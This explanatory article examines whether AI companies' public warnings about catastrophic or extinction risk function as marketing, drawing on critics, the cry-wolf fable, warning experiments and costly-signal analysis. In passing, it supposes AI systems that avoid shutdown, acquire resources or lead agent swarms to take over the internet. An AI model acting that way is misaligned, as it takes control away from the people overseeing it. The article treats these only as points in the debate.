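# Is AI companies' talk of danger a marketing strategy? Hype, repeated warnings and the boy who cried wolf

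## The accusation and its separate claims

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also warn that such systems could cause disasters, including human extinction. They still sell the systems and use them to raise money. Since at least 2019, critics have said the warnings are a form of advertising because they imply that the products are powerful. A related complaint, drawn from Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, is that people who hear repeated alarms and see no catastrophe will not listen when a real danger comes.

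When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The risk factors filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Ortutay in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, according to Mills in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

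Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because any company that sells shares on Wall Street has to disclose what could hurt its investors. Much of the list would be there whatever publicity Anthropic wanted. The company's pitch for the sale is stronger evidence. According to Ortutay, Anthropic presents its share offering as a step toward reducing the risks of AI, which makes the danger part of the case for investing.

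### Who gives the warnings

Three companies do most of the warning: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In May 2023 their chief executives, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Not every company that sells AI gives such warnings. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leaders from Meta had not signed.

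Employees also talk about the danger, sometimes against their employer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the fears were no "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

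Safety messaging means public statements by an AI company or its staff about dangers from AI, including safety reports, withheld releases, essays, testimony and resignation letters. The term doesn't include warnings from people unaffiliated with an AI company, though news stories tend to mix the two. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who signed the 2023 statement, had left Google earlier that year to speak freely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

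### A short timeline

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), announced the text-writing model GPT-2 and withheld the full version over "malicious applications".
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement.
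- 7 April 2026: Anthropic, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations, for finding and fixing software flaws.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announced the resignation from Anthropic.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest public offering on record, and closed at a company value of roughly $1.75 trillion, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

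### Five claims

The accusation that the warnings are marketing contains five claims, and critics usually mean several of them at once. Jones (2026) makes most of them within a few paragraphs of *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the campaign Pull the Plug, arguing that there is no evidence for the danger, that the people giving the warnings are promoting themselves, that citizens no longer know what to believe, and that everyday harms go unnoticed.

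1. Insincerity: the speakers do not believe what they say.
2. Benefit: the warnings help the company commercially, whatever the motive.
3. Exaggeration: the danger is smaller, or further off, than the speakers say.
4. Lost listeners: repetition makes audiences stop paying attention.
5. Distraction: the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already does.

The charge of insincerity is a claim about what people really believe, and it was already being made in 2019. The day after the GPT-2 announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, including the complaint that OpenAI was withholding the model only to stir up the media. But some of the harshest recent critics do not make this charge. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026),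 does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus rejects outright the forecast of extinction by 2030, but Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon's character against attacks.

Those critics do assert that the companies benefit from the warnings, and often that the warnings are exaggerated. The media scholar Michael Serazio makes the claim about benefit without depending on motive. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes that an extinction warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that it is part of the sell "intentional or not". He also grants that the risks can be real. Others move from effect to motive without acknowledging the difference. The subtitle of Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, describes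 the effects of disaster stories, which generate press and impress potential investors. The full title adds a motive, "So It Can Fill Its Pockets".

The marketing hypothesis is the claim that AI companies issue safety messaging, or word it as they do, because it benefits them commercially. Evidence that they benefit is not enough to establish this, since the benefit has to be the reason for the message. The hypothesis can be true even if the companies are sincere, because a company whose staff are all honestly worried could still choose to publicise the worries that make its product look strong.

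The charge of exaggeration is a claim about the technology, and only technical evidence can settle it. Sometimes the evidence concerns an omission. AI companies publish "system cards", documents that describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI told a story in the GPT-4 card but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped to produce it. A reader would think the model had done more by itself than it had. The article also notes that companies publish these cards voluntarily, unlike the risk factors in a prospectus, so it is fair to ask why a firm would want to look frightening. The article's answer is advertising. When a critic repeats an inflated claim of this kind and merely turns the promise into a threat, the scholar Lee Vinsel calls the result criti-hype.

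The remaining two claims concern audiences. Jones writes that citizens no longer know what to believe, but establishing that would take evidence from surveys or behaviour, not just an assertion in a column. The distraction claim has more supporters. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies are in effect saying "look over here" while environmental destruction and labour exploitation continue (remarks reproduced by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Marcus likewise thinks that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's present harms worse. The claim depends on attention being scarce and one worry crowding out another. Someone who became interested in AI because of an extinction story and then read about copyright or data centres would be a counterexample.

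Each of the five claims can be true while the other four are false, as an invented example shows. A firm sells software that designs pesticides, and its director announces that the software could also design a nerve gas. Suppose the director thinks this is nonsense and says it only to placate a nervous board member, but the software really can do it, sales stay flat, the public listens, and inspectors keep investigating the firm's pesticides for killing bees. Then only the claim of insincerity is true. If the director instead believes the warning, and sales rise because chemists are impressed, only the claim of benefit is true. If a sincere director has misread the test results and the software can design no such gas, the only fault is exaggeration, provided sales stay flat and the public listens. If a sincere and accurate director repeats the warning every week until newspapers stop printing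 it, and sells nothing extra by it, the only fault is the loss of listeners. And if the inspectors stop investigating the bee deaths to look into the gas, the warning has caused a distraction even though it was honest, accurate and unprofitable.

Neither Anthropic's share price nor Coxon's sincerity is enough by itself to establish whether the danger is real or how large it is.

### The fable and what it assumes

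In Infoplease's *The Shepherd's Boy and the Wolf*, a boy minding sheep near a village shouts "Wolf!" for fun more than once, and each time the villagers come running and find no wolf. When a wolf does come, the villagers ignore his cries, and the wolf kills sheep after sheep.

AI warnings only partly share the simple features that make the story of the boy who cried wolf work. In the story, one boy gives every warning, always about the same animal. The villagers can run to the flock and see within minutes that he has tricked them, and the storyteller guarantees that there is a wolf.

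The boy in the fable is a single speaker, but the warnings about AI come from many people. Altman, Hubinger and Hinton have different employers, or none, and different things to gain, so a hoax by one would not prove the others dishonest. Listeners may still treat them as one source. Jones groups Coxon's warning with Bill Gates's forecast in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, Elon Musk's about a man on Mars and Mark Zuckerberg's about life in a virtual "metaverse". Those were promises rather than alarms, made by other people about other things. They are decent grounds for doubting technology executives' predictions, but they are better seen as examples of the hype cycle, the supposed course of a technology's reputation from inflated expectation through disappointment to realistic use.

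The warnings also concern different kinds of danger. In 2019 OpenAI worried about misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. In 2026 Anthropic worried about software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The extinction statement named no mechanism, and the Los Angeles Times reported that its organisers sort the risks of AI into eight categories. If the fear about spam proved unfounded, that would be little evidence about whether attackers could exploit flaws in operating systems.

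The claims differ even more in how easily they can be checked. A claim that a model has found a flaw in a program is about as easy to test as a claim about a wolf, because the program's maintainers can look at the code. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. That warning has a date, but people could still disagree afterwards about whether AI had become capable of this. According to Jacobin, Hubinger put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute that estimate, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to check it. Waiting to see whether a warning is right can also have irreversible consequences short of extinction. For example, anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight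 model, so its maker cannot withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

In the fable the wolf is real, but whether AI poses a serious danger is disputed. A critic who is sure that it doesn't has little use for the fable, since people lose nothing by ignoring warnings about a danger that doesn't exist. The cry-wolf complaint has force only if some serious danger might one day come, whether or not it is the one the companies describe. The companies also differ from the boy in a way that favours the critics, because they build and sell the technology they warn about.

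### Counting alarms

Researchers who study warnings sort the possible outcomes in a way that the fable blurs.

| | The harm comes | The harm does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | Correct warning | False alarm, if the danger was never there |
| Nobody warned | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not present, and a miss is a harmful event that came without a warning. The boy's last cry was a correct warning that failed because of the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms weaken the response to a later warning. Alarm fatigue looks similar, but its cause is the number of warnings, whether true or false. A nurse whose monitors beep all day may stop noticing them even if every beep is justified. More accurate warnings would reduce the cry-wolf effect, but they would reduce alarm fatigue only if there were also fewer of them.

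The "if" in the table's top right cell matters a good deal for AI. A danger that was given a small chance and did not happen is not a false alarm. Suppose a careful forecaster names ten unrelated dangers and gives each a one-in-ten chance. On average, nine will not happen. If each forecast counts as a warning, the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that the event did not follow) will be about 90 percent, even though the forecaster described every risk correctly.

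A warning that prompts effective precautions can also look false afterwards, because the harm did not come. This is called the preparedness paradox. If the villagers' shouting had frightened off a real wolf before they reached the flock, they would have found only the sheep and the boy, and might well have called him a liar.

The boy also gave up nothing by shouting, so his warning was cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make without loss whether or not it is true. The villagers would have learned more from a costly signal, an act that takes too great a sacrifice for someone who does not believe what it conveys. If he had driven the whole flock home at noon and lost a day's grazing, his warning would have been harder to dismiss. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is to hold back a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, when customers would pay for it. Even that is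 a costly signal only if the publicity is worth less than the lost sales.

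## How a warning of danger can help sell AI

In most industries, publicity about a product's dangers would hurt the company selling it. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril, who writes for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, adds that nuclear power companies always played down the danger of their reactors. An AI company that says its product could end civilisation is doing something neither industry tried, and critics have suggested several ways it might benefit.

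Many of them call the practice criti-hype, though the word's meaning has shifted. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote about it in an essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. Jacobin quotes his definition as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". That describes an outside critic, such as a writer who warns that an app can control minds and so accepts the app maker's own boast. Jones uses the word for "hyperbolic self-criticism" that companies produce in order to benefit. A company may benefit from an outside critic's mistake without doing anything, so evidence of that does little to show that companies criticize themselves for gain.

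### Danger as proof of power

Brian Merchant set out the commercial logic early, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). Sam Altman had just said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology OpenAI was selling, and Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep saying so in public. He answered that buyers of automation are paying for power, so frightening them doesn't hurt sales. Someone hears that a program might remake or destroy the world, infers that it must be extraordinarily capable, and tries it, which gains the company a user. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with some of your work emails.

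Warnings about social media offer a precedent. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who saw that alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported Facebook's sales pitch. Advertisers pay Facebook to influence people, so a critic who says the platform can manipulate millions of voters gives them a reason to buy ads there.

In that case, danger is evidence of quality because the same ability produces both the harm and the service. The same is true of a model that finds flaws in software, since attackers and defenders both want to find them. But many dangers are just defects. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport compares Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI with an imaginary announcement by Ford that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. He calls this style of publicity "doom trolling" and means the comparison to show its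 hypocrisy. The comparison also shows why danger doesn't always help sell a product, because a tendency to catch fire doesn't make a truck better at hauling. A chatbot that invents court cases is dangerous in the same way, and no law firm would take the inventions as a sign of strength. If a company chooses its warnings for marketing, we would expect it to warn much more about AI that is too capable than about AI that is unreliable, which could be checked by counting the warnings of each kind.

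In Jacobin, Richard Seymour objects to how the word "goal" is used. Researchers may say that a model has a goal when its outputs follow a regular pattern, much as someone might say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. But the extinction story requires a goal that acts as a cause inside the machine and generates further goals, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. Seymour thinks criti-hype works by shifting from the first meaning to the second, which makes ordinary engineering seem to have a will of its own.

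That would explain how a warning can make a product sound more impressive than it is, but it applies to only some warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates the danger of AI pursuing its own aims from the danger of people misusing it, for instance to make biological weapons. In cases of misuse, the person supplies the goal. A system that regularly resisted shutdown could also do damage, whether or not it had anything that could properly be called a goal.

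The evidence that danger helps sell AI in this way is thin. Merchant points to ChatGPT's very fast growth and says, in an interview with Hendrix (*Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, 2023), that its scary reputation was part of the attraction. That may well be true, but ChatGPT was also free and could write a passable essay in seconds, and Merchant doesn't separate the effect of its reputation from the effect of these advantages.

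### What corporate buyers hear

Merchant thinks OpenAI needed to sell to large companies, because it was unlikely to earn most of its money from individuals paying $20 a month. Large companies respond to a different fear, that of falling behind their competitors. In March 2023 OpenAI and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released a working paper estimating that about 19 percent of jobs would see at least half of their tasks exposed to language models. A manager who reads this infers that competitors will soon cut their wage bills, and buys the software to keep up. Dan Greene of the University of Maryland objected that the researchers used the new tool "to tell its own fortune."

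Merchant cites David Noble, a historian of technology, who found that much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s came from managers' fear of missing out, whether or not the machines were useful. Those managers feared competitors who owned the machines. A warning about jobs can produce that fear, but a warning about extinction can't easily do so, because no company gains by reaching extinction before its competitors. Noble's history is therefore decent evidence that warnings about jobs help sell AI, but almost no evidence that warnings about extinction do, and those attract most of the criticism.

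Warnings of danger may also lead corporate buyers to infer that the seller is careful, however powerful its models are. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, writes that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. A company could gain customers this way even if its warnings made businesses as a whole buy less AI. However, Gioino gives no sales figures, and a buyer might have chosen Claude for its quality and mentioned safety afterwards.

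Restricting access adds scarcity. A customer who hears that a model is too powerful for general release infers that it is better than anything on sale and wants to be let in, so the company gets a queue. Merchant's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 while keeping its workings secret, saying they could fall into the wrong hands. As Merchant remarked to Hendrix, anyone could still use it for $20 a month. This kind of secrecy doesn't reduce sales and makes a product harder to copy, so it is much easier to explain commercially than keeping the product itself off the market.

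Altman has since made the same accusation against Anthropic, calling its approach "fear-based marketing" and comparing it to announcing a bomb in order to sell bomb shelters. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it benefits if people dismiss Anthropic's warnings, and Altman himself told an interviewer in 2023 that people should be happy that OpenAI was a little scared. He may still be right, since the head of a competing company has a fair idea of what impresses customers. But his comparison counts against Anthropic only if the danger isn't real. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could fix flaws in their software, and that access was useful to them if the flaws were real.

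Neither Merchant nor Altman shows that restricting access to a model raised demand for it. Showing this would require comparing orders for a restricted model with orders for a similar one on open sale, and allowing for customers who tired of waiting and bought elsewhere.

### Headlines and capital

Press coverage is the easiest channel to observe. In the interview with Hendrix, Merchant describes a loop in which a company makes an apocalyptic pronouncement, the news picks it up, a television programme invites the executive on, and then Elon Musk says that somebody must stop it, which makes more news. Jones complains that other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the coverage. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats the fear in press coverage as part of the hype that followed the release of ChatGPT, and quotes the historian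 Yuval Noah Harari's claim that new AI tools "threaten the survival of human civilisation".

Harari was not selling anything, however, and attention is not the same as demand. Companies also lose control of a warning once they make it public. Amodei complains that social media clips make his statements sound gloomier than they were to get clicks (Fortune, 16 August 2026).

The claim about investors builds on the claim about power. Vice says people warn that a technology could ruin us when they are selling something. Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, because otherwise it would be hard to justify all the capital. An investor who hears that AI could replace or destroy humanity infers that its market must include most of what humans do, and will pay more for a share of it. Hendrix suggested a gentler version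 to Merchant, in which the company asks for money to develop the technology safely and presents itself as a trustworthy steward. Seymour writes that "the risk is the justification," and Jacobin traces that reasoning to 2015, when fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the belief that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which they treat as a premise in the wider argument that such talk distracts from present harms. They find that investment did grow while people were talking about extinction. The 2024 AI Index Report put funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) at $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. But they say there is no evidence that the talk caused the growth. They prefer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT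 attracted the money and the faster development then made more people worry. They also point out that much of the literature on risk does not describe an all-powerful machine that an investor might want. Some of it concerns the misuse of language models and biological design tools.

They are right that the premise is unproven, because two things rising together doesn't show which caused which. But their own explanation is also unproven, and they offer no test to distinguish it from the critics'. Both could be partly true, with ChatGPT accounting for most of the money and fear for some. Their point about biological weapons is about what the literature contains, and investors may have heard something different. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause.

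The extinction statement cannot have brought in Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, because Merchant's column of 31 March 2023 already describes the deal and the statement came two months later. OpenAI's earlier warnings could have contributed to the deal, since the company had been issuing them since 2019.

More recent behaviour is hard to square with the idea that warnings are meant to attract investors. Amodei had predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but Fortune reported that he later toned this down, describing AI as a multiplier of output, and that Altman had made a similar turn, while both their companies were preparing to list on the stock market. If alarming forecasts raise share prices, the companies had good reason to keep making them at that point. Investors may like to hear that AI is powerful but not that voters will hate it. In that case, the commercial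 value of a warning depends on what it warns about.

### Recruits and rules

Warnings of danger can also help AI companies recruit. A young researcher who hears that AI might be the most dangerous technology ever built may decide that nothing matters more than making it safe. The companies building AI have the models, computers and salaries, so the researcher joins one, and the company gains a talented and highly motivated employee. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report a common complaint among researchers who study bias and discrimination that the story of existential risk helps recruit people for corporations already doing harm. They don't endorse the complaint, and they note that people disagree about whether companies benefit from attention to existential risk.

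Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI partly because of differences over safety and founded Anthropic, so worry about AI has drawn senior people away from one company and towards another. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that the same worry can drive people out of the industry's best-known "safe" employer. Only hiring and departure records could show the net effect, and the critics who make the complaint do not rely on any.

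There are two opposing claims about how warnings of danger affect regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of existential risk helped AI companies escape rules. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, all of which AI was already causing. On this argument, a politician who then hears that AI might wipe out humanity concludes that the present problems are small and that only the people who built the systems understand them well enough to control them, so the companies get lighter rules. Kayser-Bril notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 do not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had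 drawn up in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

This sequence of events is suggestive, but it does not show that the first caused the last. Von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law to help European industry. The final Act also obliges makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which would be an odd result if the talk of catastrophe was a campaign to avoid rules. Kayser-Bril compares the tactic to Musk's 2013 promotion of the hyperloop, a capsule transport system that existed only in theory, which the article says was meant to stop a planned high-speed railway in California. But Musk was promising something better, so the hyperloop is a precedent for distracting people rather than frightening them.

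Jones suspects the reverse, that the companies want rules because rules would raise costs and hinder their rivals, a strategy known as regulatory capture. Frightened legislators impose licences and tests, which a company with billions of dollars and a large legal department can meet more easily than a newcomer. Makers of open-weight models would be the obvious victims. Amodei says he wants "rules of the road" that leave room for such models while addressing their particular risks (Fortune, 18 August 2026). Such a statement is easy to make, but readers can check it by reading the bills his company supports and working out who would pay to comply. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives were never alone in calling for action, since academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the extinction statement, and many of them had no shares to protect.

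### Experiments on warnings and demand

Most of these channels depend on a guess about how people react to a seller's warning. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) reports four experiments in Israel that tested a version of this guess with ordinary products. In the first, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, which for half of them included a warning about the risks of smoking. They could then order packs at $2 each. Half expected delivery within 24 hours, the other half after three months. In the second, 74 women who used artificial sweeteners saw an advertisement for one, with or without a warning, and could order it either immediately or two weeks later. In another, 76 men rated a hair-loss drug, either immediately or after two weeks, and the warning was about weight gain.

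| Average result | Soon, with warning | Soon, no warning | Later, with warning | Later, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette packs ordered | 0.75 | 3.00 | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener packages ordered | 0.33 | 5.50 | 2.92 | 0.80 |
| Appeal of the hair-loss drug (seven-point scale) | 3.17 | 4.29 | 4.94 | 3.35 |

The warnings reduced demand in the short run but raised it after a delay. The researchers argue that a warning makes people think about the side effect, but also makes the advertisement seem more honest because it gives both sides. People think about distant events in broad terms, so with time thoughts of the side effect fade and the impression of honesty remains. The remaining experiment fits this explanation. Its 34 participants all saw an advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction drug that included a warning. The men who expected the drug to arrive the following year trusted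 the advertisement more than those who expected it soon (5.13 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and worried less about side effects (4.47 against 5.42).

The numbers need some care because each group in the three larger experiments had only about 18 people, and orders varied widely. In the group that ordered the most cigarettes, the average was 5.16 packs and the standard deviation was 7.38, so a few very keen smokers could have produced much of the result. Nobody received the goods. Part of the gap also comes from the plain advertisement becoming less effective over time, rather than the one with the warning becoming more effective. Other research finds that warnings can deter people, as intended. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages* describes a mixed literature on e-cigarettes, in which some addiction warnings did not change how risky people thought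 the products were and others made people less inclined to vape.

The experiments support a narrower claim about AI than the critics make. The warnings worked by increasing trust, which fits the idea that warnings attract buyers who think Anthropic is careful. The experiments don't show that buyers take danger as a sign of a powerful product, since nobody thinks a sweetener tastes better because it carries a health risk. Steinhart and colleagues also wanted to test whether voluntary warnings have a different effect from compulsory ones, an important question for AI, but their pilot studies failed because most participants would not believe that a company had given a warning voluntarily.

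Extinction warnings also differ from smoking warnings in a way that supports the critics' case. A smoker who quits protects his own lungs, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription because AI might destroy humanity is no safer, since everyone else's subscription continues. An extinction warning therefore gives a customer very little selfish reason not to buy, and even a small gain in trust or curiosity could outweigh that reason.

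Marketing experts did not predict the delayed effect. The researchers asked 23 marketing professors about the cigarette advertisement, and on average they thought opinions of the product were more likely to fall over time than to rise. That makes it a little less plausible that companies have been deliberately exploiting this effect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studied the effect of actual AI warnings by surveying the audience at a Harvard book talk on existential risk, which included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50 percent to 70 percent, and people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Talk of danger can evidently make an interested audience more worried, but a survey of beliefs about risk cannot show whether those people then bought more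 AI or less. A useful experiment would offer buyers the same model with a warning that it is too powerful, a warning that it makes mistakes, or no warning, and record how much they were willing to pay.

### Where fear drives customers away

Airlines concluded long ago that it was better not to mention danger. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airline advertisers had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might remind readers of crashes. But in the 1980s, during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights, Pan Am advertised its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says this finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

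Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake. Its television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire. In Gioino's view, engineers, investors and corporate buyers take Anthropic's worries as a sign of diligence, while the general public remembers only the tombstones.

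The airline comparison is a good one for consumers, but a crash is a failure of the product, like Newport's burning truck, and it kills the customer. A high risk of crashing doesn't suggest that a plane is unusually capable. With AI, at least some of the feared harms would come from the technology working too well. But people who dislike a technology may not make this distinction, and some of the industry's allies think the warnings are hurting it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that the chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Sacks has also quarrelled with Amodei over regulation, so he has his own reasons for wanting fewer warnings.

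Amodei answered this kind of criticism in an August 2026 post, which Willison (2026) quotes at length. He accepts that AI is unpopular and takes this seriously, but denies that warnings from him or other executives are the main cause. He calls the problem "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them. He rejects the advice to run "a glitzy marketing campaign" because the promise that AI will cure cancer now strikes most people as deceptive. He says that actually curing diseases would help instead.

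Amodei has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and he gives no figures for it. He could be right that distrust came before the warnings but wrong that they added little to it. Some of his critics, however, say that his warnings sell AI, while others say they have turned the country against it. Both could be true if the warnings win over corporate buyers and repel everyone else, but critics who call them good marketing would then have to show that the first group is worth more to AI companies than the second.

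Warnings can also raise expectations that the product fails to meet. A Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times (2024) described smart glasses whose AI could identify what the wearer was looking at, though not perfectly, and whose most useful feature was the speakers. The columnist thought people might have been more patient with early products if they had not been hearing that AI could kill them.

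Liability gives a company another reason to keep quiet. Steinhart and colleagues note that warnings about side effects protect firms from lawsuits, because the customer knew the risk and bought the product anyway. Bystanders made no such choice, so a company that says publicly that its product might kill them gets much less protection from the warning and gives their lawyers evidence that it foresaw the harm. A firm that cared only about money would have good reason to put its warnings in the terms of use, where hardly anyone would read them.

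People sometimes cite Thomas Edison as a precedent for selling through fear, but he attacked a competitor's product and never told customers that his own might kill everyone. In the late 1880s, Edison's company supplied direct current, and he campaigned against George Westinghouse's alternating current as a killer. Harold Brown, an engineer who worked with Edison's laboratory, electrocuted dogs and then larger animals in public to demonstrate the danger. Alternating current won anyway. Anthropic warns about its own models as well as its rivals', so it can gain a similar advantage only from customers who believe that all such models are dangerous and that Anthropic will be more careful with them than anyone else.

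## What the companies' conduct says about their motives

A company that expects a warning to bring good publicity will give it whether or not its executives believe it. So most safety messaging, even when it is honest, doesn't show outsiders that the executives believe it. What the executives do is better evidence, provided that it requires them to give something up.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea of costly signals to AI. The paper counts a statement or act as costly if backing down would hurt the sender politically, financially or in reputation. It describes four ways a company can take on such costs. A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break. It sinks costs when it spends money at the start, for instance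 on a facility to test models. It takes on installment costs when it commits to ongoing expenses, such as repeated inspections. It takes on reducible costs when it spends money up front that it may earn back, for instance on research into how models work, which could also produce better models.

The paper's two main industry examples were the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 and Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its first Claude chatbot. The paper treated the delay as the more successful signal, even though Helen Toner, one of its three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

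A company can fake a safety delay, however. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) evaluates signals by how hard they would be to send without doing what they stand for. A company whose model isn't ready can say it is holding the model back for safety, and outsiders can't tell from the delay alone whether that is true.

### When a sacrifice is evidence

Suppose a company is deciding whether to delay a model. Let *L* be the profit it would lose, *P* the value of the publicity, and *D* the value it places on avoiding the danger. It delays if *P* + *D* is greater than *L*. A company that thinks the danger is nonsense has a *D* of zero, so it delays only if *P* is greater than *L*. Believers and cynics therefore act differently only when *L* is between *P* and *P* + *D*.

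For example, suppose delaying a model would lose a company $500 million and bring publicity worth $200 million. A cynical company would lose $300 million overall by delaying, so it sells the model. A company that also values avoiding the danger at $400 million delays. But if the publicity were worth $600 million, both companies would delay, and nobody could tell from the delay which one was cynical.

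The alternative to the marketing hypothesis is the sincerity hypothesis, that the speakers believe their warnings and would give them even if they brought in no business. The two hypotheses make different predictions.

| | If business explains the warnings | If belief explains them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They cluster around launches and fundraising | They follow new evidence of danger, and began before there was anything to sell |
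| Spending | The company pays for precautions only up to the value of the publicity | It also pays for precautions that customers never notice, and gives up sales |
| Other companies | Competitors copy a message that works | Companies differ as their leaders' beliefs differ |
| Who speaks | People who gain if the company does well | Also people with no stake, and people who lose by speaking |

### Timing

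People feared advanced AI before today's AI companies existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of machines smarter than people before DeepMind was founded in 2010, when no company had a chatbot to advertise. So AI companies did not make up the danger to sell their products. Critics can reply that advertisers rarely invent the fears they use. Alarm companies, for example, use an existing fear of burglars to sell alarms.

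Fundraising should be a better test. In 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a very hopeful essay about what AI could do for the world. That timing is odd if talk of danger is what attracts investors. A critic could plausibly answer that hope attracts them too, and that a company can use whichever message suits its audience. But if the marketing hypothesis is equally compatible with either message before a funding round, it can't predict when a company will use each one.

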